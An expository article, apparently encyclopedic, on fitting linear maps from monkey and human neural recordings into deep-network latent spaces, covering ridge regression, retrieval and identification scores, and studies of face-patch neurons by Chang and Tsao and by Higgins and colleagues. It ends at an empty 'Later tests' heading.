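# Linear mapping from neural activity into deep-network latent spaces

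## How a linear map from neurons to a latent space is fitted and judged

Neuroscientists use linear mapping from neural activity into deep-network latent spaces to study what a population of neurons represents about an image. They record from many neurons while an animal or a person looks at images. They also pass each image through a pretrained deep network, which turns it into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the image's latent, or embedding. Then they fit a linear map from the neural responses to those vectors. A map that also works on images not used to fit it is a neural decoder, which estimates a new image's latent from the neural response to that image. A second pretrained network, the generator, can then produce an image from the estimate.

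Linear readouts are much older than deep networks. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) traces them back to work in 1986 that predicted the direction of a movement from a weighted combination of motor-cortex neurons' activity. By 1999, Stanley and colleagues could roughly recover pixel values from neurons in a cat's lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex. Since then, the target has changed from pixels to deep-network latents. Pixels suit cells close to the eye, but neurons further along the ventral stream respond to textures, shapes and whole objects, so a latent is a more natural thing to predict from them. The ventral stream is the chain of areas from V1 through V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT) that supports object recognition. If a linear map is enough to predict the latent, the brain and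 the network may organize images in similar ways. How strongly a good prediction supports that conclusion depends a good deal on how researchers fit and score the map.

### From spikes to a picture

The THINGS Ventral-stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD; Papale et al., 2025) is a convenient example. Two macaques with electrode arrays in V1, V4 and IT each saw 22,248 training images once and 100 test images 30 times, for 200 ms per showing. *Monkey Perceptogram* (Fei, Ravishankar et al., 2025) describes a decoder built on these recordings that has all the standard components.

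The map's input is spiking activity, the brief electrical pulses of neurons. An electrode usually picks up spikes from several neurons at once, and this combined signal is called multi-unit activity. Fei and colleagues count spikes in short time bins. In their analysis of one monkey, they use 1,024 electrodes and ten 40 ms bins, so the response to a single image is a list of 10,240 numbers. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reduces the data further, to one number per electrode, by averaging activity in a window around that site's response peak. It also drops sites with a reliability of 10% or less.

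The analyst then standardises each input by subtracting its mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation (a z-score). Ridge regression penalises all weights alike, and without this step an electrode that gives small numbers would need a large weight to have the same effect as the others. The analyst uses the training means and standard deviations to standardise the test responses too, as in *Simple Models, Rich Representations* (Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi, 2026), which compares decoders on the same two monkeys.

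The image shown to the monkey also goes through the network whose latent space serves as the target. This network is frozen, so its weights don't change during fitting. Fei and colleagues use two targets at once. One is an embedding from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The other is from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a latent vector from which it can reconstruct the image. They train only the linear maps from spikes to these two vectors.

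The fitted maps convert the standardised response to a held-out image into two predicted latents. UnCLIP, a diffusion model that generates images from CLIP embeddings, combines them into an image. Researchers usually average the response to a test image over its repeats before applying the maps. If the noise is independent from one showing to the next, averaging 30 repeats reduces it by a factor of about 5.5, so the published scores are based on a much cleaner signal than a single showing produces.

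### The ridge formula

Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the training images. Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights. In the notation of Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, slightly simplified, the fitted map is

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - W^\top x_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2 .$$

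Here $n$ is the number of training images, $x_i$ is the column of $d_{in}$ neural responses to image $i$, and $y_i$ is the column of $d_{out}$ numbers in that image's latent. $W$ is a table of weights with $d_{in}$ rows and $d_{out}$ columns, one weight for each pair of input and latent dimension, and $W^\top$ is that table with its rows and columns swapped. $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of a vector's squared entries, and $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The number $\lambda$ is zero or positive and sets how strongly the fit penalizes large weights.

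Setting the derivative to zero gives $X^\top (XW - Y) + \lambda W = 0$, and hence

$$\hat W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y ,$$

where $X$ stacks the responses with one row per image, $Y$ stacks the latents in the same order, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The predicted latent for a new response $x$ is $\hat y = \hat W^\top x$. Each column of $\hat W$ depends only on its own latent dimension, so ridge regression with a thousand-dimensional target amounts to a thousand separate regressions on the same spikes. (All of their predictions together stay inside the space that the training latents span, a limit that goes by the name of output dimension collapse.)

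A tiny case shows what the penalty does. Suppose there are two neurons and three images, the responses are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the latent has a single dimension with values 2, 1 and 3. Then

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the weights are (2, 1), and all three predictions are exact. With $\lambda = 1$ the two diagonal entries rise from 2 to 3, and the weights become (1.375, 0.875). The prediction for the third image is then their sum, 2.25, instead of 3. The smaller weights are still better by the ridge criterion, because their squared error of about 0.97 and penalty of about 2.66 add up to 3.625. The exact weights have no error but a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5.

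The weights shrank unevenly, the first neuron's by 31% and the second's by 12.5%. The original weights are the sum of a part the neurons share and a part in which they differ: (2, 1) = 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1). Ridge regression multiplies the shared part by 3/4 and the difference by 1/2. The general factor is $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s^2$ is the sum of squared responses along a pattern, here 3 for the shared pattern and 1 for the difference. Ridge regression therefore leaves the weights almost unchanged along patterns in which the population varies strongly from image to image, and shrinks them much more along patterns in which it hardly varies. In real recordings the weak patterns are often mostly noise, which ordinary regression would amplify because it divides by $s^2$.

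In the toy case the best $\lambda$ is zero, because the data contain no noise and a map fitted to any two of the three images without a penalty predicts the third correctly. Real spikes are noisy and need some penalty, which the analyst chooses by cross-validation. The analyst splits the training images into several parts, for example five, fits the map on four of them with each candidate $\lambda$, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served once as the test. The analyst then takes the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error and fits the final map on all the training images. *Brain2GAN* (Dado, Papale and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure for models that predict a monkey's neurons from latents. It spaced the candidates by effective degrees of freedom, the sum of the factors $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, which in the toy case drops from 2 to 1.25 when $\lambda$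 rises from 0 to 1.

*Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (2026), which fits linear probes from compressed spike data to cursor movements, uses a shortcut called generalised cross-validation, which approximates leaving out one sample at a time without refitting. Ciferri and colleagues use a simpler shortcut and set aside 10% of the training images. Whichever method is used, the test images must not influence the choice. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*, a later account of what appears to be Ciferri and colleagues' project, states that the 100 test images are in neither the training nor the validation set.

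Shrinkage causes trouble when the predicted latents are passed to the generator. The three true latents in the example have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.82, while the ridge predictions, 1.375, 0.875 and 2.25, have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.57. A generator trained only on latents with the full spread will produce something bland or odd from a vector so close to the middle. Fei and colleagues therefore shift and rescale their predictions to match the mean and variance of the training latents. In the example, this gives 1.82, 1.10 and 3.08, close to the true values. But rescaling adds no information. If the spikes barely predict a latent dimension, the ridge output stays near the average, and rescaling it mostly amplifies noise, which the generator will render as clearly as real signal.

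### What different latent spaces keep

The choice of target limits what a decoder can recover. Most studies use targets from five families, including principal component analysis (PCA), the only linear one, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish the generator's output from real images.

| Latent space | How an image gets its vector | What survives | What tends to get lost |
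| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA of pixels | Projection onto the directions in which images vary most | Overall brightness, coarse layout | Fine detail; anything that is not a weighted sum of pixels |
| VAE, and the very deep VDVAE | An encoder compresses the image so that a decoder can rebuild it | Layout, colour, texture | A clear marking of object category |
| GAN | Often no direct route, since the generator runs only from vector to image | Whatever the generator can draw, in fine detail | Images unlike the generator's training set |
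| Classifier layers | Activations in one layer of a network trained to name objects | Edges in early layers, object parts and objects in late ones | Differences that do not help naming |
| CLIP | An encoder trained on images with captions | Meaning: what sort of thing is in the picture | Exact position, shape and colour |

Kamitani and colleagues point out that even fairly high layers of a classifier hold enough information to reconstruct an image that looks like the original, given a suitable optimisation procedure. They also recommend first reconstructing the image from its true latent, which requires no brain data. If the result does not resemble the original, a decoder that predicts the same latent can do better only by luck.

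A photograph has no known GAN latent, and methods for estimating one lose information. Dado and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their monkey only GAN-generated pictures, for which they had the exact latents. Their main experiment therefore does not show how well the approach would work on real photographs. Many pipelines pair a target for meaning with a target for appearance rather than choosing between them, as Fei and colleagues do with CLIP and a VAE.

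### Decoding and encoding

A neural encoding model predicts the activity of each neuron from the latent. The algebra is the same as for a decoder with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged, but success means something different. A decoder combines the whole population to estimate one property of the image, so its success shows that the population contains information about that property. An encoding model is fitted to one neuron at a time and succeeds when the latent accounts for much of that neuron's activity.

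Encoding and decoding weights also mean different things. Suppose neuron A fires in proportion to the latent plus some noise, and neuron B carries only that same noise. The best decoder is A minus B, with weights 1 and −1. Neuron B's firing is unrelated to the picture, so an encoding model would give it a weight of zero, but the decoder gives it as large a weight as neuron A. To learn what a neuron prefers, one should therefore look at its encoding weights. Fei and colleagues take the 1,024 encoding weights from CLIP to one electrode in one time bin, treat them as a CLIP embedding, and use unCLIP to generate an image of what the electrode prefers.

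Researchers can also fit an encoding model, which predicts neural activity from latents, and then invert it. VanRullen and Reddy did this in *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018), using functional MRI, which measures blood oxygenation in small blocks of tissue (voxels) rather than spikes. Four people each saw about 8,000 faces over eight sessions. The researchers modelled each voxel as a weighted sum of 1,024 latent dimensions plus a constant, then solved these equations for the latent of a new face given its voxel pattern. With around 100,000 voxels per person, a direct regression from voxels to latents would have had far more inputs than images. The encoding model needed only 1,025 weights per voxel, which 8,000 faces are enough to estimate.

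### The case for a linear map, and how well it holds

A practical reason to keep the map linear is that neural data are scarce. Dado and colleagues had 4,000 training images per stimulus set, and they estimate that learning the whole path between image and response from scratch could take up to millions of images. If a pretrained network supplies the nonlinear part of the path, only the linear part has to be learned from neural data. *Hyperrealistic neural decoding for reconstructing faces from fMRI activations* adds that this split lets researchers compare hypotheses, since each network offers a different set of candidate features and the same simple fit tests them all. *Spiking Neural Networks for fMRI-Based Visual Semantic Decoding* (2026) holds the form of the decoder, the preprocessing and the penalty fixed across networks, so that differences in score mainly reflect the target, though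 a single $\lambda$ may suit one target better than another.

A second reason is that one can inspect the weights, with the caution above about which weights to read.

The third is philosophical. Kamitani and colleagues define a linear readout as an operation that maps activity patterns linearly to outputs, "determining if information is explicitly encoded within the pattern". The thought is that a powerful nonlinear decoder could extract almost anything. The eye's light-sensitive cells contain all the visual information about which object is in view, since later stages of vision depend on their signals, but few people would say that these cells represent objects. A weaker decoder, such as a linear one, can find only information that is already in a usable form. For example, suppose a latent equals 1 when exactly one of two neurons fires, and 0 when both fire or neither does. The two neurons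 determine the latent completely, but the best linear fit over the four equally likely cases is a constant 0.5, so a linear decoder recovers no information about it.

This argument holds up less well than its popularity suggests, for two reasons.

A linear map with many inputs can be quite flexible. Fei and colleagues also analyse a monkey with 512 electrodes in IT, and their maps use its activity in 24 time bins of 25 ms. That makes 12,288 inputs per image, against 8,640 training images. With more inputs than images, an unpenalised regression can typically fit the training latents perfectly, even if the latents are shuffled among the images. Ciferri and colleagues' spike decoders did worse with more inputs. When they averaged each electrode's signal over 200 ms, a linear map fitted by squared error picked the right image out of 100 in 21.4% of cases. When they used all 200 time points separately,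 about 205,000 inputs, the figure fell to 10.1%. Any map on the averages is also a possible map on the full data, so the drop must come from the fitting, and overfitting is the obvious explanation.

Overfitting of this kind lowers the score on new images, so a good held-out score is still good evidence that the spikes carry some information about the images. The score can be misleading, though, because the concepts in the test images also appear in training. The TVSD training set covers all 1,854 object concepts in the THINGS collection, with 12 images of each, so a map that had learned little more than a typical latent for each concept could still score fairly well.

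A deeper objection is that only the last step is linear. The latent is a highly nonlinear function of the image, and researchers choose it from many options, often because it works. VanRullen and Reddy welcome this nonlinearity. They think the latent space, rather than the brain decoder, should absorb the complexity of faces, and that an effective space resembles the brain's own closely enough for a linear map to suffice. On their view, a linear fit supports the claim that the brain's and the network's transformations of the image agree up to a linear map. Whether the fit does support that claim depends on how much worse linear fits to other targets are.

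They fitted the same kind of linear model to two targets with 1,024 dimensions each: the latents of a VAE trained with a GAN objective, and PCA components, which are linear in the pixels. In telling the true face from one wrong face, the deep latents gave 95.5% accuracy and PCA gave 87.5%, where chance is 50%. PCA therefore achieved most of the improvement over chance without any nonlinearity, and only the remaining 8 points are evidence for the deep network's geometry in particular. Even that evidence should be discounted somewhat, because all the faces the subjects saw had first gone through the VAE-GAN, which removed whatever it could not represent, and each target's score used distances in its own space. Human raters preferred the VAE-GAN pictures in 76.1% of trials, but its generator would draw more convincing faces than PCA from almost any input.

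Researchers who study language models ran into the same difficulty with linear probes, small classifiers that read a property such as part of speech from a model's internal activity. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the same probe is trained to predict an arbitrary label assigned to each word type. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can only succeed by memorising words. They called the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity, and found that some popular probes had little of it. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how compactly a probe can transmit the labels, which reflects how hard the property is to extract as well as the final accuracy. Others intervened on the activity by removing a property to see whether the model's behaviour changed, and found that what a probe can decode is a poor guide to what the model uses. Neural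 decoding has no standard counterpart to selectivity. The crudest version would shuffle the latents among all images, but shuffling them only among images of the same concept would be more informative, because it would isolate what a map has picked up beyond the category.

### Two scores, and a number to distrust

Pairwise identification tests whether the predicted latent for a test image is closer to that image's true latent than to the latent of one other test image, with closeness usually measured by correlation. The score is the share of correct comparisons over all pairs, and chance is 50%. Some studies apply the same test to reconstructed images by passing the reconstruction and the original through another network, so the score also reflects the generator's contribution. A decoder that captures only broad categories can do well on pairwise identification.

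Retrieval accuracy is a stricter measure. The analyst ranks every candidate image by its closeness to the prediction, often using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test trials in which the true image ranks first, and top-5 accuracy is the share in which it ranks among the first five. Chance accuracy depends on the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, it is 1% for top-1 and 5% for top-5. With 980, it is about 0.1% for top-1. Ciferri and colleagues prefer retrieval to image generation as a first test because the quality of a generated image may come from the generator rather than the brain data. They acknowledge that retrieval only works with a fixed set of candidates.

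The same predictions can score very differently on the two measures. VanRullen and Reddy's 95.5% pairwise accuracy corresponded to 65% when the true face had to beat all 19 others, and the 87.5% for PCA corresponded to 41.25%. If the comparisons were independent, the figures would have been 42% and 8%. The actual figures were higher because errors cluster in the poor predictions, each of which loses to many faces. When a paper reports only pairwise accuracy, the second score therefore cannot be calculated from it.

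Ridge regression does not exactly optimise either score. It minimises squared distance to the right latent without taking the wrong ones into account, whereas retrieval depends on telling them apart. A second study, *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi, 2026), used human fMRI to compare ridge regression with linear maps trained by a contrastive loss, which pulls each prediction towards its own image's embedding relative to the others in the batch. Among about 980 photographs, top-1 accuracy rose from 15.8% with ridge regression to 24.3% with the contrastive loss, and adding nonlinear layers lowered it to 20.9%. Part of the gain came from pooling data from several people, since the contrastive model reached only 18.8% when each person had a separate model. Still, a modest ridge score may reflect a mismatch between fitting and scoring as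 much as missing information in the brain.

A raw similarity score is untrustworthy on its own, because latents in one space often share a large common component. If every latent is the sum of a common vector of length 2 and an image-specific vector of length 1, all mutually orthogonal, then the latents of two unrelated images have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A decoder that ignores the spikes and always returns the common vector scores 0.89, but can do no better than chance in pairwise identification.

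Dado and colleagues report an average cosine similarity between predicted and true latents of 0.80 for natural images and 0.55 for faces. The order reversed when they compared pictures instead of latents, using deep features from a recognition network, with 0.25 for natural images and 0.59 for faces. The latent scores therefore don't show that natural images decoded better, though the picture comparison is also shaky because it used a different recognition network for each image type. As a baseline, the team used random latents drawn from the same distribution as the test set. The predictions from the brain were always closer to the true latents, which rules out pure chance. But this baseline is easy to beat, and even the decoder that ignores the spikes in the example above would do so, with 0.89 against 0.8. The average training latent is a stricter baseline and requires no extra recording.

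## Faces reconstructed from single neurons in the monkey face patches

A few dozen numbers can describe a front-view face quite well, so faces are one of the few kinds of object for which researchers can build a latent space by hand. Macaques also have face patches, small regions of IT with high concentrations of neurons that respond far more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) combined such a latent space with recordings from these patches. They recorded 205 single neurons in two monkeys, 106 in the middle face patches (ML/MF) and 99 in the anterior medial patch (AM), which earlier work suggested was the last stage of face processing in IT.

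### A face as 50 numbers

Chang and Tsao built the face space with a technique called the active appearance model. They marked 58 landmarks by hand on each of 200 front-view photographs, and the positions of these landmarks describe the shape of the face. They then warped each photograph until its landmarks sat at the average positions. The brightness pattern of the warped image describes what they call shape-free appearance. PCA on each description separately gave 25 shape dimensions and 25 appearance dimensions. The model can also generate a fairly realistic face from any list of 50 numbers by adding the appearance to the average face and then moving the landmarks.

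They drew 2,000 random faces from this space and showed each one for 150 ms, three to five times per neuron. Because the faces came from the space, their coordinates were known exactly, an advantage that Dado and colleagues later gained by using GAN-generated pictures. For the same reason, the results provide little information about details of real faces that the 50 numbers leave out.

Chang and Tsao used ordinary linear regression to predict each of the 50 features from spike counts 50 to 300 ms after the face appeared. They fitted it on 1,999 faces, predicted the features of the one left out, and repeated this for every face. The regression had plenty of data, with almost 2,000 images for 205 inputs, and they used no ridge penalty. They then turned the predicted features into pictures, which closely resembled the faces the monkeys had seen.

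The decoded features were closer to the true face than to any other face in a random set of 40 about 75% of the time, against a chance level of 2.5%. Two decoders that looked up training faces with similar neural responses did much worse. One returned the features of the nearest face, and the other averaged the features of the nearest 50. The linear map therefore did more than match each face to its neighbours. Human raters who saw a reconstruction next to the true face and one distractor picked the true face 88.3% of the time. This fell to 69.6% when the distractor was the most confusable of 39 other faces.

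Chang and Tsao recorded the neurons one after another over many sessions, so the decoder was never tested against the noise that neurons often share when they fire at the same moment.

### Flat at right angles

Chang and Tsao separately tested whether each neuron responds linearly, since a good linear decoder doesn't prove that it does. For each neuron, they averaged the 50-number descriptions of all the faces, weighting each face by the number of spikes it evoked. This spike-triggered average gives the neuron's preferred axis, the direction in face space that drives it. Firing rates rose steadily along this axis. On average, a neuron responded significantly to 6.1 of the 50 features, mostly shape features in ML/MF and mostly appearance features in AM.

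In an axis code, the rate is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant,

$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0 ,$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the face and $\mathbf{c}$ the preferred axis. The main rival was an exemplar code, in which a neuron fires most for one particular face and less for others the further they lie from it. The two codes are hard to tell apart along the preferred axis, because a neuron tuned to an extreme face would also produce a ramp over the range of ordinary faces. They differ at right angles to it.

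Suppose a space has two features and a neuron's preferred axis is (0.8, 0.6). The face (1, 1) has a projection of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 on that axis. Moving the face two units at right angles to the axis gives (−0.2, 2.6), which looks quite different. Its projection is −0.16 + 1.56 = 1.4, so the axis code predicts the same firing rate for both faces. A neuron with an exemplar code centred on (1, 1) would fire less to the second face. In a 50-dimensional space, a face can change in 49 independent directions without affecting an axis neuron's response.

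Chang and Tsao found that the AM neurons' tuning along such directions in the 25-dimensional appearance space was almost flat. Simulated exemplar neurons, matched to the real ones in noise and selectivity, had clearly bell-shaped tuning. Even AM neurons that fired for only a few faces had flat tuning in the other directions, which may explain why some of them respond to several faces with no obvious resemblance.

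In their most direct test, Chang and Tsao computed a neuron's preferred axis while still recording from it, made 144 new faces that varied along this axis and along one direction at right angles to it, and showed them to the same neuron. Across 22 neurons, responses varied only 8.5% as much along the second direction as along the preferred axis. This is stronger evidence than a regression score, because they predicted the responses before making the pictures.

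The axis model also predicted responses to 100 faces left out of the fit better than the exemplar model did, explaining 56.9% of the variance on average, compared with 41.7%. Noise in the neurons limited any model to about 71%, so the axis model explained about 80% of the explainable variance. Both models passed their output through a third-order polynomial, so "linear" here allows for a curved response.

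The same comparison shows that the axis model's fit depends heavily on the coordinates. When Chang and Tsao replaced the shape and appearance features with 50 principal components of the raw pixels, the model explained only 29.9%. A weighted sum of pixels can't express the warping step, which seems to account for much of the difference. Some of the gap may also arise because the faces were drawn from the shape-and-appearance space, where exactly 50 numbers describe each face. But using 100 pixel components raised the score only to 31.1%, so a shortage of components is probably not the main problem.

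The code was also similar for front-view and profile faces. For 46 AM neurons, the preferred axes for the two views were highly correlated across the appearance features, and a single linear map identified faces in both views well above chance.

In a commentary also titled *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected to the claim, repeated in the popular press, that the study had "cracked the code" of individual face recognition. They wrote that others had proposed long before that populations of neurons encode faces together, and that the idea of one neuron per face was a straw man. They are right about the history. But the exemplar model that Chang and Tsao tested is subtler than one neuron per face, because its neurons respond in a graded way to all faces, and the flat tuning does count against it.

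It is less clear how general the axes are. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a 2024 follow-up on face memory, notes that researchers had previously examined the axis code only for unfamiliar faces. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that a face neuron's axis for faces is uncorrelated with its axis for other objects, and that its tuning changes during the response.

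*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports a 2022 experiment that swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between photographs of macaques. Neurons in AM and a neighbouring patch responded mostly to local features and showed little selectivity for combinations of them. Most of Chang and Tsao's 50 dimensions change several parts of the face at once. The first shape dimension, for example, alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. A neuron that responds only to the eyes could therefore appear to combine half a dozen features in their space. Such a neuron could still have an axis in the space, because its axis need not be one of the 50 dimensions that the experimenters chose.

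### Any re-mixing of the latents predicts equally well

This is a general problem. Suppose one neuron's rate follows how much a face smiles, $s$, and another's follows its age, $a$. Now describe each face by the two numbers $u = s + a$ and $v = s - a$ instead. Since $s = (u+v)/2$ and $a = (u-v)/2$, a linear model based on $u$ and $v$ predicts both neurons exactly as well as before. In the first description each neuron needs one feature, and in the second it needs both, but the regression score is identical. In general, if $\mathbf{g} = M\mathbf{f}$ for any invertible matrix $M$, then

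$$\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} = (M^{-\top}\mathbf{c})\cdot\mathbf{g} ,$$

where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $M$ with its rows and columns swapped. An axis in one description is an axis in every other. The directions in which the neuron stays flat survive the re-mixing too, so even the flat-tuning test leaves open which features, if any, single neurons stand for.

Ridge regression changes this only a little. When the latents are the inputs, as in an encoding model, rotating them leaves the penalty unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Stretching some latents relative to others changes how strongly each is penalized, which can change the scores. When the latents $Y$ are the target, as in a decoder, the fitted weights are linear in $Y$, so replacing $Y$ with $YM$ at fixed $\lambda$ multiplies the predictions by $M$, for any $M$. If $M$ is a rotation, all distances and angles stay the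 same, and so do all retrieval and identification scores.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that linear encoding and decoding describe the geometry of a whole population and disregard what the individual neurons are tuned to. Several other standard methods do the same, including representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between images in two systems.

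*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) passed the activations of vision networks through sparse autoencoders, which re-express them as features that are mostly inactive for any given image. Linear prediction of human brain voxels then improved by 13.9% for one network and 3.5% for another. The improvement may come from the autoencoder's nonlinearity, which can give the regression features that no rotation of the original activations could. The prediction score still doesn't measure whether any single feature matches any single neuron.

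A brain and a network share a basis if their individual units carry the same features. Supporting that claim requires a test whose result changes when the latents are re-mixed, so a good regression score is not enough.

### A network whose units stand for single properties

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) devised such a test in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. The recordings came from an earlier study by Chang and Tsao, who both co-wrote this paper too. They covered 159 AM neurons in two monkeys that had viewed 2,100 greyscale photographs of faces.

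Their network was a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with one extra setting. For each image $x$, the encoder gives every latent unit a mean and a spread, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from values $z$ drawn with those means and spreads. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \beta\, KL\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big] .$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. In the second, $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's description of the image, $p(z)$ is a standard bell curve for each unit, the same for every image, and $KL$ measures how much the two differ. A unit that carries no information about the image can match the bell curve exactly and add no penalty. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE, and a higher β penalizes information more heavily.

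A high weight on the $KL$ term encourages the network to put each property on its own unit. Suppose that the picture depends on one property, which varies across faces with a standard deviation of about 1, and that the decoder needs to know it to within about 0.1. If a single unit carries the property, the average $KL$ term is 2.3. If two units carry it equally, each can be a little less precise, with an error of about 0.14, but the total is still 3.9 for the same reconstruction. The $KL$ term depends on the basis because the encoder represents uncertainty separately for each unit. Researchers call the result disentangled when separate units follow separate properties.

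The objective doesn't refer to age or smiling, so whether the units mean anything to people has to be tested. Higgins and colleagues varied one unit at a time, showed the changing faces to 300 people, and asked them to choose a label from 17 options. On average, 32.1% of people chose a unit's most popular label, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% for the worst of the 11 units to 70.5% for the best. Some units clearly represent something like gender or a smile, and others have no agreed label. Some of the disagreement was between similar labels, such as hair length and hair density.

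### Scoring the match unit by unit

Higgins and colleagues compared units with neurons using what they call the alignment score. They first predicted each neuron's activity from the latent units with lasso regression, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, whereas ridge penalises the sum of their squares. The lasso penalty makes the fit depend on the basis. Suppose one latent with weight 1 predicts a neuron, so the absolute sum is 1. After the latent axes are rotated by 45°, the same prediction requires two latents with weights of about 0.71 each, and the absolute sum rises to 1.41, although the sum of squares is still 1. Lasso also sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps show which units matter.

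The score then measures how concentrated each neuron's weights are. Let $R_{dj}$ be the size of the weight from unit $d$ to neuron $j$, $D$ the number of units, and $p_{dj}$ the share of neuron $j$'s total weight that comes from unit $d$. The neuron's contribution is

$$C_j = \rho_j\Big(1 + \sum_d p_{dj}\log_D p_{dj}\Big) ,$$

where $\rho_j$ is the neuron's share of all the weights in the model, and the full score is the sum over neurons. The part in brackets is 1 if a single unit does all the work and 0 if every unit contributes equally. It falls slowly in between. With 50 units, a neuron that draws equally on two of them gets 0.82, and one that draws equally on six still gets 0.54. A neuron that no unit helps to predict has no weights and so doesn't count at all. The score also ignores whether many neurons all rely on the same unit. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling*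 (2024), a thesis, carries the same score over to MT, an area whose neurons respond to motion.

The team trained 400 β-VAEs, using 40 values of β with ten random starting points each, and kept the 51 most disentangled for the main comparisons. To estimate the highest score they could hope for, they treated random subsets of 10 to 50 of the real neurons as models and scored them against all 159. The subsets scored below 1, which the team attributes to several neurons having similar tuning. The β-VAEs scored about as high as the subsets, with no significant difference (p = 0.43). This doesn't establish that the two are equal, but with about 50 scores in each group, the test would have detected a large difference.

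They also beat all the rival models, which included an ordinary VAE, a plain autoencoder, PCA, a large face-recognition network and the shape-and-appearance space from the 2017 study. That space needs about six features on average to explain one neuron. A random baseline with equally sparse latents scored lower, so sparseness alone doesn't account for the result.

To test the effect of re-mixing, Higgins and colleagues then recomputed the alignment scores using artificial neurons, each a random weighted sum of the 159 real ones. The scores dropped sharply for both the β-VAEs (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁹) and the neuron subsets. The β-VAE's units therefore match the recorded neurons better than they match mixtures of them, which an ordinary regression score could not have shown.

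The mixtures were a weak comparison, though, because all the random weights were positive, which made each artificial neuron a kind of average over the whole population. Even if the real neurons were completely uncorrelated, any two of these averages would have a correlation of about 0.64. A random rotation would have kept the artificial neurons as distinct from one another as the real ones, making it a fairer test of whether the brain's own axes are special. The tiny p-values come from comparing many trained networks with the same 159 neurons, so they show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky training run, but not how well it would hold in other monkeys.

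Across all 400 models, the alignment score had a correlation of 0.96 with how disentangled the model was. The disentanglement measure uses no neural data. It compares networks that differ only in their random starting point and is high if they learn the same units. The correlation is probably the most persuasive result in the paper, since the models share an architecture and training set and differ mainly in β. Raising β also switches units off, which could raise both scores by itself. But the relationship also held among networks with the same β, so β can't fully explain it.

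A model can have a high alignment score and still explain little of what the neurons do. The β-VAEs explained less of the total variance in firing than most of the other models. Only about 10% of neurons had a single β-VAE unit that explained more than half as much of their variance as all 50 shape-and-appearance features together. Some neurons do match single units one-to-one, but these matches don't account for much of the population's activity.

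### Faces from twelve neurons

The team then used the match to reconstruct faces. They paired each latent unit with a different neuron, choosing the set of pairs with the highest overall correlation, and predicted each unit from its paired neuron alone. This decoder is far more restricted than the one in the 2017 study, where all 205 neurons contributed to every feature. The team tested it on 62 faces that the monkeys had seen but the network had not been trained on.

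The best β-VAE needed 12 neurons to reconstruct faces, compared with 30 for the plain autoencoder and 27 for the ordinary VAE. Both of those models were better than the β-VAE at rebuilding faces from their own latents. But 300 people ranked the β-VAE's pictures from neurons above the autoencoder's, and their rankings showed no significant difference between the β-VAE and the VAE. Disentangling therefore gave pictures of about the same quality from fewer than half as many neurons. The predicted latents were also closer to the true ones for the β-VAE than for any other model, but only narrowly so against the autoencoder (p = 0.02).

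The figure of 12 neurons could be misleading, because they were the best matches out of 159 and a random dozen would presumably do worse. The decoder also contributes a lot, since it has learned from about 2,100 aligned, front-view, greyscale faces and will turn almost any 12 numbers into another such face. Higgins and colleagues call their result stronger than that of VanRullen and Reddy, whose reconstructions from human fMRI required 1,024 latent dimensions. The two results are hard to compare, because Higgins and colleagues used single neurons and uniform greyscale portraits, while VanRullen and Reddy used voxels and a much more varied set of faces.

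A related worry is that the networks learned from mirror images of the photographs the monkeys saw, so anything peculiar to that collection could appear in both the latents and the neural responses. The photographs came from seven databases, with 913 of the 2,162 from a single one, and both the networks and the neurons could easily pick up differences between databases in lighting or in who was photographed. The team found a similar pattern when it tested the models on the 62 new faces with a simpler measure, one-to-one correlation, but those faces came from the same databases. The small training set also limited the β-VAE, which found at least twice as many disentangled dimensions when the team trained it on a more suitable collection.

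### Later tests

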